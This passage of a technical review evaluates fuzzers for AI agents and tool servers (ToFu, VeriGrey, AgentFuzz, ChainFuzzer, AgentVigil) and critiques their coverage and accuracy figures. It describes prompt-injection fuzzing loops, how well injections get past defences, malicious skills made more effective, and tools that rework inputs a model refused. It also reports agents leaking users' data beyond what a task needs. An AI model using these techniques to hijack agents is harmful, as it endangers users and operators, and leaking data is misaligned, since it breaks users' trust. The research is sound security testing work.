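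The analysers also differ in which dangerous behaviour they count as a bug. VIPER-MCP's agent reported exploits on four servers where ToFu found nothing. All four involved tools whose purpose is to run code or commands, which ToFu treats as normal use. Sun and colleagues also exclude such tools from their definition of a vulnerability, so by that definition the exploits on these four servers should not count.

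In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by applying one rule to every analyser's reports on a sample of 100 servers. They counted a report as correct only if a person could reproduce the reported effect in an isolated machine. The share of correct reports was 0 percent for Cisco's scanner (0 of 2), 19 percent for the code scanner Semgrep, 37 percent for Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, 51 percent for a language model working alone and 83 percent for the researchers' own system, SCAN-MCP (124 of 150). Cisco's scanner produced only two reports because the researchers used just one of its three modes. It flagged 46 servers in Ananto and colleagues' study, which used all three.

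Even this rule measures only how many reports are correct, not how many bugs an analyser misses. When Zha and colleagues switched off SCAN-MCP's filters, reports rose from 150 to 519 and confirmed findings from 124 to 168. Reports that needed an unavailable login counted as unconfirmed, so some of them may also be real.

Chen and colleagues, who built the larger collection of servers, found the same problem on a wider scale. Existing scanners flagged 96.89 percent of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a manually checked sample were correct.

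### What the edge counts show

ToFu's coverage levelled off quickly. Ananto and colleagues tested 34 servers in 24-hour runs, and 73 percent of the tools reached 90 percent of their final coverage within the first minute. ToFu found 231 of the 253 confirmed bugs with a 60-second budget. The other 22 took between 111 seconds and 70 minutes.

In the long runs, 80 percent of the reproducible bugs first appeared within a minute. That is a better guide to whether a minute is enough than the 91 percent implied by 231 out of 253, because only 34 servers had long runs. The other 239 may have late bugs that their shorter runs missed.

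"Final coverage" also means the most edges that the fuzzer reached, not all the edges in the tool. A tool that rejects every call at its login check can therefore reach 100 percent of its final coverage almost at once. Coverage sometimes kept growing in tools where the fuzzer got further. The researchers plotted eight tools with different patterns of growth. Five gained edges after the first minute, including one that went from 187 edges to 495. None of the eight gained any after about an hour.

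Edge counts also cannot be compared between tools. For Python, Atheris counts edges in the server's package and the libraries loaded with it, so a tool can score highly because it uses a large library. For JavaScript, ToFu counts blocks of code in the server's own files, up to 1,024 per tool. Adding or averaging the two counts would mix different units.

A tool can count as executed even if it fails. ToFu executed all 123 tools on a server for Sitecore, a system for managing websites, but only one ever returned success because the rest failed at login. Counting tools called would give 100 percent coverage, while counting successful calls would give 0.8 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged seven of the server's tools from their code, including two that fetch any address the caller supplies, but confirming those flaws at runtime requires a working Sitecore system. The 273 servers counted as usable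 include both this one and the Google Workspace server, where one tool also succeeded.

The problem affects many more servers than these two. The other analysers flagged 88 servers that ToFu did not. About 63 percent of those failed to start under ToFu, hung, or rejected every input at a format or credential check before it reached the tool's main logic. Ananto and colleagues conclude that ToFu is limited by access to that logic rather than by fuzzing time.

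### Removing parts of ToFu and repeating runs

The researchers also tested ToFu with its parts removed one at a time. They did not check these results by hand, so the figures below are counts of candidate bugs.

| Configuration | Tools executed | Candidate bugs | File access outside the permitted area | Reflected markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ToFu (mean of three runs) | 1,502 | 430 | 101 | 197 |
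| Automatic seeds instead of the model's | 1,371 | 396 | 91 | 194 |
| Only the 11 checks that always run | 1,501 | 311 | 0 | 237 |
| Both of these changes | 1,369 | 293 | 0 | 233 |
| No seeds | 1,258 | 244 | 1 | 122 |

With only the 11 permanent checks, ToFu executed as many tools as before but reported no cases of file access outside the permitted area. The total number of bugs reported fell by only 28 percent, because reports of reflected markup increased. A reader who saw only the number of tools executed and the total number of bugs could not tell that an entire class of bug had disappeared from the reports.

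Seeds had the largest effect on the number of candidates. Without them, ToFu found 43 percent fewer, even though it still used edges to guide the search. None of these experiments switched off edge guidance, so they do not show how many bugs it helped to find. Since coverage usually levelled off within a minute, good seeds may account for much of what ToFu found.

Running all 74 checks on every tool was no slower, but it more than doubled the number of reports. Over 90 percent of the reports on tools that only this version flagged were false, but it found 13 real bugs that the normal version missed. Five were in one JavaScript server for WordPress, where the model had selected a check that works only with Python tracers.

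To see how much results vary by chance, Ananto and colleagues ran the full version three times with the same stored replies from the model, so only the fuzzer's choices differed. The totals were close, at 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but the bugs were not all the same. The researchers compared each pair of runs using the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two runs, measured as the number of bugs found in both divided by the number found in either, was between 0.75 and 0.81. At 0.78, two runs with 430 bugs each would share about 377, and each would have about 53 that the other missed. Only 342 bugs appeared in all three runs. The total can therefore stay stable while the bugs found vary a good deal, so a bug that disappears from the next report has not necessarily been fixed.

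### Code and sequences beyond a single call

Many tools are thin wrappers around much larger programs. A browser tool may have a few dozen lines of its own code and rely on the open-source browser Chromium for nearly everything else. ToFu's edge count excludes Chromium's code, so it can level off while most of the software that handles the hostile input remains untested. Ananto and colleagues suggest collecting coverage from such components as well, but each would need its own instrumentation.

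ToFu also tests one call at a time. Some bugs appear only after an earlier call has created a file, opened a session or changed a setting that a later call relies on. Testing data flows that cross several tools requires running those tools in sequence. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 of these multi-tool chains in nine of their 100 servers. When they called only the last tool in each chain, from the same clean starting state, they could not reproduce any of the harmful effects.

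## VeriGrey: new sequences of tool calls as the signal

Zhang and colleagues released VeriGrey in March 2026. Unlike ToFu, which leaves the agent out, VeriGrey tests the whole agent, including its model. It searches for indirect prompt injections and uses sequences of tool calls much as AFL uses edges: it keeps an input if the agent responds with a sequence that the fuzzer has not seen before.

### The measurement loop

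VeriGrey is a grey-box fuzzer because it wraps each tool in a small logging function. When the agent calls a tool, the wrapper records the tool's name and arguments as one label and adds it to the run's sequence. It then runs the tool and returns the result unchanged.

Each campaign keeps the user's task fixed and varies only the injected text. It also has a list of injection tasks, which are the actions an attacker wants from the agent, such as sending an email to an outside address. The campaign then proceeds as follows:

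1. Write one seed for each injection task from a standard template, run the agent on each seed, and store the resulting sequences.
2. Choose a seed and decide how many variants to make from it.
3. Write a variant and run the agent with it.
4. If the agent carries out an injection task, save the variant as a vulnerability.
5. If it does not, compare the run's sequence with the stored ones. If the sequence is new, store it and add the variant to the seeds.
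6. Repeat from step 2 until the agent has carried out every injection task or the budget runs out.

To write the variants, a language model adapts the injected text to the task that the user gave the agent.

VeriGrey uses the oracle in step 4 and the feedback signal in step 5, so an injection that fails can still become a seed if it makes the agent do something new.

VeriGrey makes more variants from some seeds than from others. A seed gets one variant if its run included a new tool, one if it included a new transition (two calls in an order not seen before), and one if the whole sequence was new. Suppose a campaign on a file-handling agent has so far recorded two sequences, "list, read, write" and "read, list". Ignoring arguments, the rule would treat four further runs like this:

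| Next run | New tool | New transition | New sequence | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read, list | no | no | no | not kept |
| read, list, read, write | no | no | yes | 1 |
| list, write | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| list, delete | yes | yes | yes | 3 |

In any run with at least two calls, a new tool creates a new transition, and a new transition creates a new sequence. The three tests therefore form a scale from 1 to 3, with new tools at the top.

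AFL's rule would discard the run "read, list, read, write" because none of its steps is new. VeriGrey's main experiment allowed only 100 runs per campaign, so keeping every new sequence was practical.

### Measuring attack success

Zhang and colleagues ran this experiment on the *AgentDojo* benchmark (2024), which has 97 user tasks and originally had 629 security test cases. It now has more than 900 combinations of a user task and an injection task, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* by Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026). Debenedetti and Tramèr also helped create the benchmark.

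AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, a calendar and file storage; a bank; a travel booking service; and the messaging platform Slack. Each has marked places where an attacker's text could plausibly appear, such as the body of an email. After a run, fixed code checks the state of the simulated environment, for example whether the agent sent a particular email, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own report or on grading by another model.

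AgentDojo also tests whether the agent can complete each injection task when a user asks for it directly. This is useful because an agent that doesn't carry out an attacker's instructions may have resisted them or may be unable to do the task.

The main measure in the VeriGrey study is the injection task success rate:

injection task success rate = (injection tasks that the agent carried out at least once) / (all injection tasks in the campaign)

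If a campaign has eight injection tasks and the agent carries out six of them at least once in 100 runs, the rate is 75 percent. The rate does not count how many times each task succeeded, so it is not the chance that a single injection works. Campaigns had 8.7 injection tasks on average, which allowed about 11 runs for each.

On each of three models, Zhang and colleagues ran two campaigns per user task, one with VeriGrey and one with a black-box baseline. The table gives the average success rates in percent.

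| Model | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7 | 70.7 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6 | 81.7 | 14.1 |

The paper's abstract describes the GPT-4.1 result as "33% additional efficacy", but that figure is in percentage points, and the relative increase in the success rate was 88 percent. The gain was smaller on the other two models.

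Success rates varied widely between settings. With GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 16.1 to 48.2 percent in the office workspace and from 78.1 to 100 percent in Slack. Once a method reaches 100 percent, the benchmark can't measure any further improvement.

Zhang and colleagues built the baseline themselves because the code for AgentVigil, the black-box fuzzer that inspired it, was not available. Their version keeps every variant, makes one new variant from each seed and does not tailor the injection to the user's task. The experiment therefore shows that VeriGrey beats a simple black-box fuzzer, but not that it would beat AgentVigil.

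The differences between models are also hard to interpret, because the same model ran the agent and wrote VeriGrey's injections. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash may have succeeded less often because it resisted them better or because it wrote weaker ones. Hofer and colleagues found that more capable attacking models produce more effective injections.

### How much the feedback contributes

VeriGrey differs from the baseline in both its feedback and its mutation method, so the 33-point gain does not measure the value of coverage. To separate their effects, Zhang and colleagues removed each in turn and repeated all 97 campaigns on GPT-4.1. Without feedback, VeriGrey kept every variant and mutated each seed once. The table gives success rates in percent. It groups injection tasks by AgentDojo's difficulty labels, which reflect the number of steps and the sensitivity of the action.

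| Configuration | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 55.2 | 7.6 | 11.3 | 37.7 |
| VeriGrey without its mutation method | 60.2 | 10.1 | 13.4 | 44.0 |
| VeriGrey without feedback | 79.1 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 59.6 |
| Full VeriGrey | 88.1 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 70.7 |

Removing the feedback lowered the success rate by 11.1 percentage points overall and by 21.7 points on hard tasks, where the rate halved. Removing the mutation method had a larger effect. The researchers report an overall drop of 25.8 points, although the two rates in their table differ by 26.7. The wording of the injections therefore mattered more than the coverage signal, but the signal still clearly helped.

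Zhang and colleagues suggest that feedback helps most on hard tasks because those tasks need more steps, and a search for new sequences tends to favour long and complex ones. This is plausible, but the difficulty labels are a rough guide, since all four configurations did better on hard tasks than on medium ones.

The table also suggests that feedback helps little without good mutations. The second row, which has feedback but not the mutation method, and the baseline, which has neither, differ by only about 6 points overall and 2 points on hard tasks. If the agent ignores nearly every injection, its runs differ mostly by chance, and the fuzzer has little to select from. This comparison is approximate because the instructions for writing variants may have differed in other ways.

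The 11.1-point drop may also reflect more than the effect of coverage. In the full version, the model that writes a new variant receives a list of the tools the agent called after the previous attempt, which it can use to revise a failed attempt. Zhang and colleagues describe the reduced version as using no feedback from tool calls. If this means that the model no longer received the list, the drop combines the effects of losing that information and losing the rule for selecting seeds.

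Each configuration also had only one campaign per user task. Averaging over 97 tasks reduces the effect of chance, but the tasks share four environments and their injection tasks, so they are not independent. Repeating the campaigns, as Klees and colleagues recommend for ordinary fuzzers, would show how much the 11.1-point figure varies.

### Defences, deployed agents and newer models

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 with four defences on a random third of the benchmark's user tasks. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool call. Data delimiters mark the start and end of each tool's output, and the model is told to ignore any commands between them. An injection detector checks each output and stops the agent if it finds something suspicious. A tool filter has the model list the tools the user's task requires at the start, then blocks the others.

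| Defence | User tasks completed when there is no injection (%) | Injection task success, baseline (%) | Injection task success, VeriGrey (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 41.2 | 69.7 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 86.5 | 17.4 | 65.2 |
| Data delimiters | 81.0 | 36.4 | 67.6 |
| Injection detector | 50.4 | 5.2 | 21.6 |
| Tool filter | 81.7 | 12.8 | 17.4 |

Prompt sandwiching prevents more than half of the baseline's successful attacks but very few of VeriGrey's, so a developer who tested it with the baseline alone would overestimate its protection. The injection detector is more effective but stops the agent from completing many legitimate tasks. Of the four defenses, the tool filter best balances stopping attacks with letting the agent complete legitimate tasks.

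The filter also affects how to interpret coverage. If an agent can call only three of its twelve tools, even thorough tests will reach few tools and transitions, so low coverage is partly a sign that the defence works.

VeriGrey's injections also disrupted the users' own tasks, a harm that the injection task success rate does not measure. With no defence, the agent completed the user's task in 85.0 percent of runs without an injection, but in 42.2 percent during VeriGrey's campaigns.

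In a separate study of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, VeriGrey succeeded on nine of ten injection tasks and the baseline on six. With a tool filter, the totals fell to five and three. All of these campaigns used the same user task. With the filter, the baseline succeeded on one injection task that it had failed without it, which was probably chance, since a filter should not make an attack easier.

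OpenClaw, a personal assistant, uses "skills" that combine a tool with instructions. Anyone can publish a skill, and Zhang and colleagues took ten malicious ones from the public registry. Before modification, one of the ten worked on each of three models. After VeriGrey modified them, with up to 20 runs per skill, ten worked on Kimi K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2. The experiment did not include a black-box fuzzer for comparison, so the results show that the agent was vulnerable but not whether sequence feedback helped find the vulnerabilities.

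The three models in the main experiment date from 2025, and no independent group appears to have published a replication on newer ones. The closest later evidence comes from Hofer and colleagues, who tested automated attacks on 80 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo in June 2026. Their strongest method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, uses one model to write injections and another to score the agent's response from 1 to 10. The score reflects how far the agent moved towards the attacker's goal, not whether its behaviour was new.

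The method had a success rate of 45.2 percent against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but only about 5 percent against GPT-5. The rate for GPT-5 rose to 30 percent when a success in any of four independent attempts counted. The attack method, budget and measure all differ from VeriGrey's, so these figures do not predict how VeriGrey would perform on GPT-5, but they suggest that its 70.7 percent on GPT-4.1 may not carry over to stronger models. The OpenClaw results, however, show that some newer models remained easy to attack in a different setting.

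### How easily a run counts as new

VeriGrey's label for a tool call includes the arguments. Taken literally, this means two runs have different sequences if one searches a mailbox for "budget" and the other for "the budget", even if both searches return the same emails. Zhang and colleagues don't describe any step that removes or simplifies the arguments before comparing sequences.

When Yagubyan repeated requests, GPT-4.1 averaged only 1.6 distinct sequences of tool names in ten runs. If VeriGrey compared only names, an unchanged input would therefore seldom look new after the first few runs.

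GPT-4.1's arguments varied more. For calls at the same step of two runs, the Jaccard index of their name-and-value pairs averaged 0.69.

These small differences make longer sequences less likely to match. Suppose that each call has a 70 percent chance of having the same arguments as the matching call in an earlier run, independently of the other calls. A run of three calls would then match the earlier run about 34 percent of the time (0.7³), and a run of eight calls about 6 percent of the time (0.7⁸). Comparing against many stored sequences makes a match more likely, but long runs could still often look new when nothing important had changed.

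If almost every run counts as new, VeriGrey keeps almost every variant, as the black-box baseline does. The only guidance left would come from the extra variants for new tools and transitions, and the transition test would also stop being useful if it included arguments. The ablation shows that the feedback as a whole helped, but it did not test the three kinds of novelty separately.

Leaving out the arguments would reduce this noise. In Yagubyan's experiment, success was related to the order of tools but not to their arguments. Agents completed 90.2 percent of runs correctly where the order was most consistent, compared with 61.2 percent where it was less consistent. Many differences in arguments were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitalization.

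But those were ordinary tasks with no attacker, and a harmful call may differ from a safe one only in its arguments. Gemini CLI's command-line tool, for example, can do very different things depending on the command it receives, but a fuzzer that recorded only tool names would record every command as the same action.

Exact comparison also ignores how different two sequences are. A run with one extra lookup counts as new, just like a run that uses entirely different tools. Yagubyan used a measure that distinguishes the two:

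similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer sequence)

An edit inserts, removes or replaces one tool name. A sequence of three calls and the same sequence with one lookup added have a similarity of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Two sequences with no tools in common have a similarity of 0.

*GraphACM* (2026) measures an agent's consistency differently. It combines repeated runs into a graph, merges the points where the agent was in an equivalent state, and compares what the agent did next at each merged point. An extra call then appears as a difference at one point rather than making the whole run distinct. This method requires a rule for deciding when two states are equivalent, and the choice of rule also affects the result.

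### Attack success without a coverage figure

Zhang and colleagues use coverage to guide the search but report only attack success. They do not report how many tools, transitions or sequences VeriGrey and the baseline reached, so readers cannot check whether VeriGrey explored more behaviour than the baseline, or whether the campaigns with the most new sequences also found the most vulnerabilities.

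A percentage of sequences would mean little in any case. An agent with ten tools has 100 possible transitions, counting repeated calls to the same tool, but 10 + 10² + 10³ + 10⁴ + 10⁵ = 111,110 possible sequences of up to five calls, even without arguments. A campaign of 100 runs could produce at most 0.09 percent of them, and most of the rest would serve no purpose. A fuzzer can still use new sequences to guide its search, but judging the tests by a percentage requires a fixed list of things to reach.

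Other researchers have proposed such lists. The simplest is the list of available tools, which *AgentAssay* (2026) uses for one of its five coverage measures. The paper notes that this measure counts a tool the same whether the agent makes one trivial call to it or many varied ones.

*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) starts from a map of which tools each agent in a multi-agent system may use, which tools are restricted and which agents can delegate work to others. Its four measures count the agents, permitted tool links, restricted tool links and delegation links that the tests reached. The totals are fixed because they come from the system's declared structure. However, a link between an agent and a tool does not show the order of calls, which VeriGrey uses.

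*FLARE* (2026), a coverage-guided fuzzer for systems of several agents, reached higher coverage than the other fuzzers in its comparison and found 16 failures in how agents used tools. Among the other fuzzers, one that used a language model to write inputs beat the Python fuzzer Frelatage on most measures but fell slightly behind on one. The study also found that many current systems are so simple that ordinary runs already cover their basic behaviour, so a high coverage score may reflect the simplicity of the system more than the quality of the tests.

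Even a complete record of which tools an agent called, and in what order, would not show whether data from one call reached the next. For example, an agent that reads a private file and emails its contents to a stranger calls the same two tools in the same order as one that reads the file and then sends an unrelated email.

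## ChainFuzzer: data flows that cross several tools

Data-flow testing measures whether data from one step of a program reaches another. Its basic unit is the def-use pair, which joins a place where a program gives a variable a value to a place where the program reads that value before anything overwrites it. *A Survey on Data-Flow Testing* (2017) traces the idea to work by Herman in 1976. Full coverage means that the tests exercise every pair at least once, which is harder than taking every branch. Consider four lines of simplified code:

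```
text = user_note
if use_web: text = fetch_page()
if publish: post(text)
else: save(text)
```

Suppose one test fetches a web page and saves it, and a second test posts the user's own note. Together they cover every branch but only two of the four def-use pairs. They miss the pair a security tester would care about most, in which text from a web page is posted.

Security testers usually concentrate on flows from a source to a sink. A source is a place where untrusted data enters the system, such as a web page, and a sink is a sensitive operation that the data might reach, such as running a command. Given a list of such flows, coverage is easy to define:

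source-to-sink coverage = (listed flows that the tests exercised) / (all listed flows)

For agents, the hard part is writing the list. The model passes data from one tool to the next and may shorten or rephrase it along the way, so there is often no line of code connecting the two tools.

### AgentFuzz: aiming at sensitive operations

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AgentFuzz, a directed fuzzer for agents. A directed fuzzer tries to reach a chosen place in the code, whereas AFL and VeriGrey keep any input that produces something new.

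AgentFuzz searches an agent's code for calls to a fixed list of sensitive functions and traces the function calls that lead to each one. A language model reads the names of those functions and writes a request that should make the agent use them. For a calculator tool, this might be a request to work out 3 × (4 + 5). AgentFuzz runs the request and gives it a score:

F = 0.5S + 0.5D − P

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the target in meaning. D is 1 divided by the shortest distance in the code from the run to the sink. P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz selects the same request or the same target chain, so that it doesn't get stuck. AgentFuzz then rewrites the request with the highest score, either to make the agent choose the right tool or to supply an argument that satisfies a condition in the code.

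With these weights, meaning counts for far more than distance. A perfect match in meaning adds 5 points, while a run that stops one step from the sink gains only 0.5. Agents often select a tool by name while running, so an analysis of the code may find no path from the request to the tool, in which case D is zero. Distance is the usual guide in directed fuzzing, but it helped very little by itself in Liu and colleagues' experiments. AgentFuzz found 27 vulnerabilities with distance alone, 26 when it chose requests at random and 34 with the full score.

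The 34 vulnerabilities were in 14 of 20 open-source agents, and the researchers confirmed all of them by hand. At the time of publication, 23 had CVE identifiers in a public register of software flaws. The agents contained 828 calls to sensitive functions, but 34 out of 828 is a poor measure of how well AgentFuzz detects vulnerabilities, because few of the remaining calls appear to be exploitable. Liu and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 83 calls that AgentFuzz had not flagged and found one real vulnerability. In 78 of the others, user input could not influence the sensitive function, and in the remaining four, checks in the code blocked harmful input.

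Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 34 of 35 known vulnerabilities, a recall of 97 percent. But the list of known vulnerabilities came mostly from AgentFuzz itself. LLMSmith, the other tool in the comparison, found ten, all of which AgentFuzz also found. The random sample gives a more independent estimate. If one in 83 of the roughly 794 other calls is vulnerable, AgentFuzz missed about ten vulnerabilities and its recall is closer to 78 percent. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single case, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from one missed vulnerability to about 50.

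In the missed case, the agent stored text from one request and passed it to a sensitive function during a later request. AgentFuzz tests one request at a time, so it could not follow the text through storage.

### From a sink back through the tools

ChainFuzzer (Wu, Nan and colleagues, March 2026) looks for data flows that pass through several tools. It links two tools directly when the output of one can serve as an argument to the other, and indirectly when one saves content in a file, database or index that the other can read later.

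Suppose a user asks an agent to find a small script that converts oven temperatures, save it and run it. The agent has four tools, called `search`, `download`, `write_file` and `run_file`. ChainFuzzer would handle them as follows:

1. **Find the sinks.** ChainFuzzer checks each tool's code against a catalogue of functions that run commands, run code, send network requests, query databases or fill in templates. A tool counts as a sink tool only if its inputs can affect what such a function receives. `run_file` qualifies because its argument decides which file runs. A tool that always runs the same fixed command does not.
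2. **Trace backwards.** `run_file` can read a file that `write_file` created, which is an indirect link. `write_file` accepts the text that `download` returns, and `download` accepts a web address from the results of `search`, so both of those links are direct.
3. **Filter out implausible chains.** A language model discards chains that an agent would be unlikely to use for a realistic task. For example, a tool that summarises a document could feed one that creates a database index, since both handle text, but few tasks would call for that.
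4. **Drive the agent along the chain.** A language model writes a request that spells out the steps. If the agent departs from the chain, ChainFuzzer uses the trace to find out why. Perhaps a file didn't exist yet, or the agent stopped to ask for permission. It then edits that part of the request and tries again, until the agent completes the chain five times in a row or the budget runs out.
5. **Check the effect.** ChainFuzzer puts a test value where outside data enters the chain and watches the sink. In this example, the downloaded script could simply print a known word. If the word appears, data from the web has reached `run_file` and decided what it ran.

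When the model refuses a test input, ChainFuzzer tries altered versions of it, which allows it to confirm many more flaws.

The rule for indirect links connects any tool that can save content to any tool that can read saved content, without checking that they use the same file. An agent with five tools that save content and six that read it would get 30 links, many of them useless. ChainFuzzer therefore relies on its language model to remove the useless ones.

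### Counting chains and vulnerabilities

Wu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agent applications. The agents ran on GPT-5.1, and ChainFuzzer used GPT-4o for the steps that need a language model.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications | 20 |
| Tools | 998 |
| Sink tools | 199 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Chains that the agent completed five times in a row | 2,213 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 365 |
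| Confirmed vulnerabilities that need several tools | 302 |

The vulnerabilities affected 19 of the 20 applications. The whole experiment took 68 hours, 236,000 tool calls and about 121 million tokens.

The table's rows count different things (tools, chains and vulnerabilities), so dividing one row by another can mislead. Several chains may expose the same vulnerability, so finding 365 vulnerabilities across 2,213 chains does not mean that 16 percent of the chains were vulnerable. Wu and colleagues call the 365 vulnerabilities unique but give no rule for deciding when two chains share one. There are more vulnerabilities than sink tools, so some sink tools must account for several vulnerabilities, and repairing one such tool might remove all of its vulnerabilities. Klees and colleagues found the same kind of overcounting in crash reports.

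The count also depends on who the attacker is. In 225 cases, the test value came from the user's own request, and in 140 it came from outside content such as a web page. A user who makes an agent run commands on a company's server may be attacking the company, but a user who does the same on their own laptop may just be using the tool. Sinks that run commands account for 121 of the vulnerabilities, and for these ChainFuzzer requires only that the test value influences the command. The ToFu study excluded tools whose purpose is to run commands, but Wu and colleagues do not mention doing so.

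Thirteen of the 20 applications also appear in the AgentFuzz study, but this doesn't make 365 and 34 comparable. The studies used different models and counting rules, and Wu and colleagues did not run AgentFuzz or any other fuzzer as a baseline. They report no CVE identifiers or confirmations from developers. Their evidence for ChainFuzzer's design comes from removing its parts one at a time:

| Configuration | Vulnerabilities | Types of sink with a vulnerability |
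|---|---|---|
| Full ChainFuzzer | 365 | 5 |
| Without chain extraction | 63 | 3 |
| Without repairing requests | 96 | 4 |
| Without altering refused inputs | 132 | 5 |

We learn little from the first removal, because without chains ChainFuzzer can test only single tools, and the 63 vulnerabilities it then finds match the number of single-tool vulnerabilities that the full version found. The drop from 365 to 96 is more informative because it shows that the agent seldom completes a chain reliably unless ChainFuzzer repairs the request. Most vulnerabilities depend on more than one of these parts, so the three drops add up to 804, more than twice the total, and can't show how much each part contributed.

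### Precision without recall

Wu and colleagues checked ten extracted chains from each application by hand. They counted a link as correct if the tools' interfaces and code showed that data could pass along it, and a chain as correct only if all its links were. They judged 714 of 740 links (96.5 percent) and 183 of 200 chains (91.5 percent) correct.

These figures measure precision, which is the share of extracted items that are real:

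precision = (real chains that ChainFuzzer extracted) / (all chains that ChainFuzzer extracted)

recall = (real chains that ChainFuzzer extracted) / (all real chains in the applications)

Wu and colleagues did not measure recall, so the number of real chains that ChainFuzzer missed is unknown. This matters for coverage because the agent reliably completed 2,213 of the 2,388 candidate chains, or 92.7 percent. A reader could take that as the share of the applications' data flows that the tests covered, but the denominator includes only the chains that ChainFuzzer extracted. If it completes real chains at about the same rate, then:

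coverage of real chains ≈ 0.927 × recall

The tests would cover about 65 percent of the real chains if recall were 70 percent, and about 46 percent if it were 50 percent.

ChainFuzzer can lose real chains at each of its first three stages. Its catalogue of sinks has no entries for sending an email, deleting a file or making a payment, so a chain that ends in one of these may never reach the list. A small catalogue can cause many misses. In the AgentFuzz study, LLMSmith missed 25 of the 35 known vulnerabilities, 16 of them because it recognised only three sensitive functions. ChainFuzzer's linking rules may also miss a connection that the tools' interfaces don't reveal. The language model may then discard a chain because it looks implausible, although an attacker has no reason to prefer plausible tasks. Wu and colleagues did not check a sample of the discarded chains.

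The best available evidence on recall comes from *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a related system that shares some authors with ChainFuzzer. *AgentRaft* studies agents that send a third party more of a user's data than the task requires. Lin, Wu and colleagues built graphs by hand for four test agents, covering 233 functions and the 720 real links between those functions. AgentRaft found 653 of the links, a recall of 90.7 percent, and reported 42 that did not exist. It mostly missed links that depended on unstated assumptions or unusual data formats.

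Recall for whole chains is probably lower, because missing any one link means missing the chain. If AgentRaft finds each link independently with a probability of 0.907, it will find a complete three-link chain about 75 percent of the time (0.907³). The graphs also contain only direct links, so they do not show how many flows through files or databases an extractor would miss. Lin and colleagues did not report recall for the whole system, because nobody has a complete list of the chains that leak data.

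The denominator can also be a list of every flow that the code allows. The AgentFlow system (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) builds this list by analysing an agent's source code without running it. It can follow information through shared memory. For example, if a research agent writes to a session that an email agent reads, AgentFlow records a flow between them even though neither calls the other. It cannot predict which tools the model will choose, so it includes every flow that the program's structure permits. Some of these flows may never happen, so even perfect tests could score below 100 percent.

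Wang and colleagues planned to look for missed risks by manually reviewing 100 agents that had powerful tools but no AgentFlow report, alongside 100 agents with reports. A similar review of the tool combinations that ChainFuzzer rejected would give at least a rough idea of its recall.

A coverage figure can vary considerably depending on which operations are counted. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) identified 23,866 potentially sensitive operations in 67 collections of agent code, but found evidence for only 9,821 of them that a relevant input could reach the operation. If a set of tests exercised 2,000 of those 9,821, it would cover 20 percent of the shorter list and 8 percent of the full one. Both lists are imperfect because the full one includes operations that no input can influence, and the shorter one omits operations that inputs can reach only through flows Cui's analysis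 missed.

### Reachable chains and ordinary use

An agent may be able to complete a chain that it would not follow in normal use. ChainFuzzer's requests name the steps in order, but in a sample of 200 chains, the agents followed the first version of the request in only 27 percent of runs. After ChainFuzzer revised the requests, the agents followed them in 95 percent of runs. The increase shows that ChainFuzzer is good at steering agents, but it does not measure how often users make requests that lead to these chains.

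ChainFuzzer's method is realistic for the 225 vulnerabilities that start with the user, because a malicious user can write a step-by-step request. For the 140 that start with outside content, the attacker may control a web page but not what the user asks, whereas ChainFuzzer controlled both. The results for these 140 show that harm is possible when a user makes a suitable request, and the risk in practice depends on how common such requests are.

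AgentRaft provides some evidence that unguided testing rarely finds these chains. In an office setting with 76 chains known to leak data, requests that a language model wrote without the graph of links exposed at most a fifth of the chains after 300 attempts. With the graph, AgentRaft exposed 75 of the 76 after 150 attempts. AgentRaft had discovered those 76 chains itself, so its score looks better than it would on an independent list. The low score for unguided requests is stronger evidence, although requests written by a language model may differ from those of real users.

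Lin and colleagues also tested five existing agents on 474 chains, with five requests for each chain. The requests were for ordinary tasks, such as emailing the date and amount of a payment to an auditor, with no attacker involved. An agent leaked data if it sent something that the user had not asked it to share and the task did not need, such as the card number. When an agent leaked data on a chain at all, it did so on an average of 3.8 of the five requests. A tester who tried only one request per chain would have missed about a quarter of these cases, while still counting most of those chains as covered.

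All five agents used the same model and tools, and each completed between 464 and 471 of the 474 chains at least once, for coverage of 98 or 99 percent. But among the runs that completed the intended chain, the share that leaked data ranged from 12 percent for Claude Code to 34 percent for Codex.

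## AgentVigil, SIRAJ and X-AgentRed: counting attack goals, risk types and service combinations

ChainFuzzer reads an agent's source code, and VeriGrey puts a wrapper around each tool. A company that tests someone else's agent may not be able to do either. It can still count things that don't require this access, such as the attack goals that succeeded, the types of harm its tests aimed at, or the tools and services that appear in the traces.

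### Attack tasks as coverage

*AGENTFUZZER* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the black-box fuzzer now called AgentVigil. AgentVigil looks for indirect prompt injections, so it controls only the outside content that the agent reads, and its only feedback is whether each attack worked. Its predecessor, GPTFuzzer, controls the whole input and looks for prompts that make a chatbot break its rules.

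A yes-or-no answer gives a fuzzer little guidance, because when every variant fails, none looks more promising than the others. AgentVigil gets more information by trying each injection on many attack tasks. An attack task pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal, as in AgentDojo. The injections are templates with blanks for the goal, so AgentVigil can try the same wording on different tasks. It then scores the seed:

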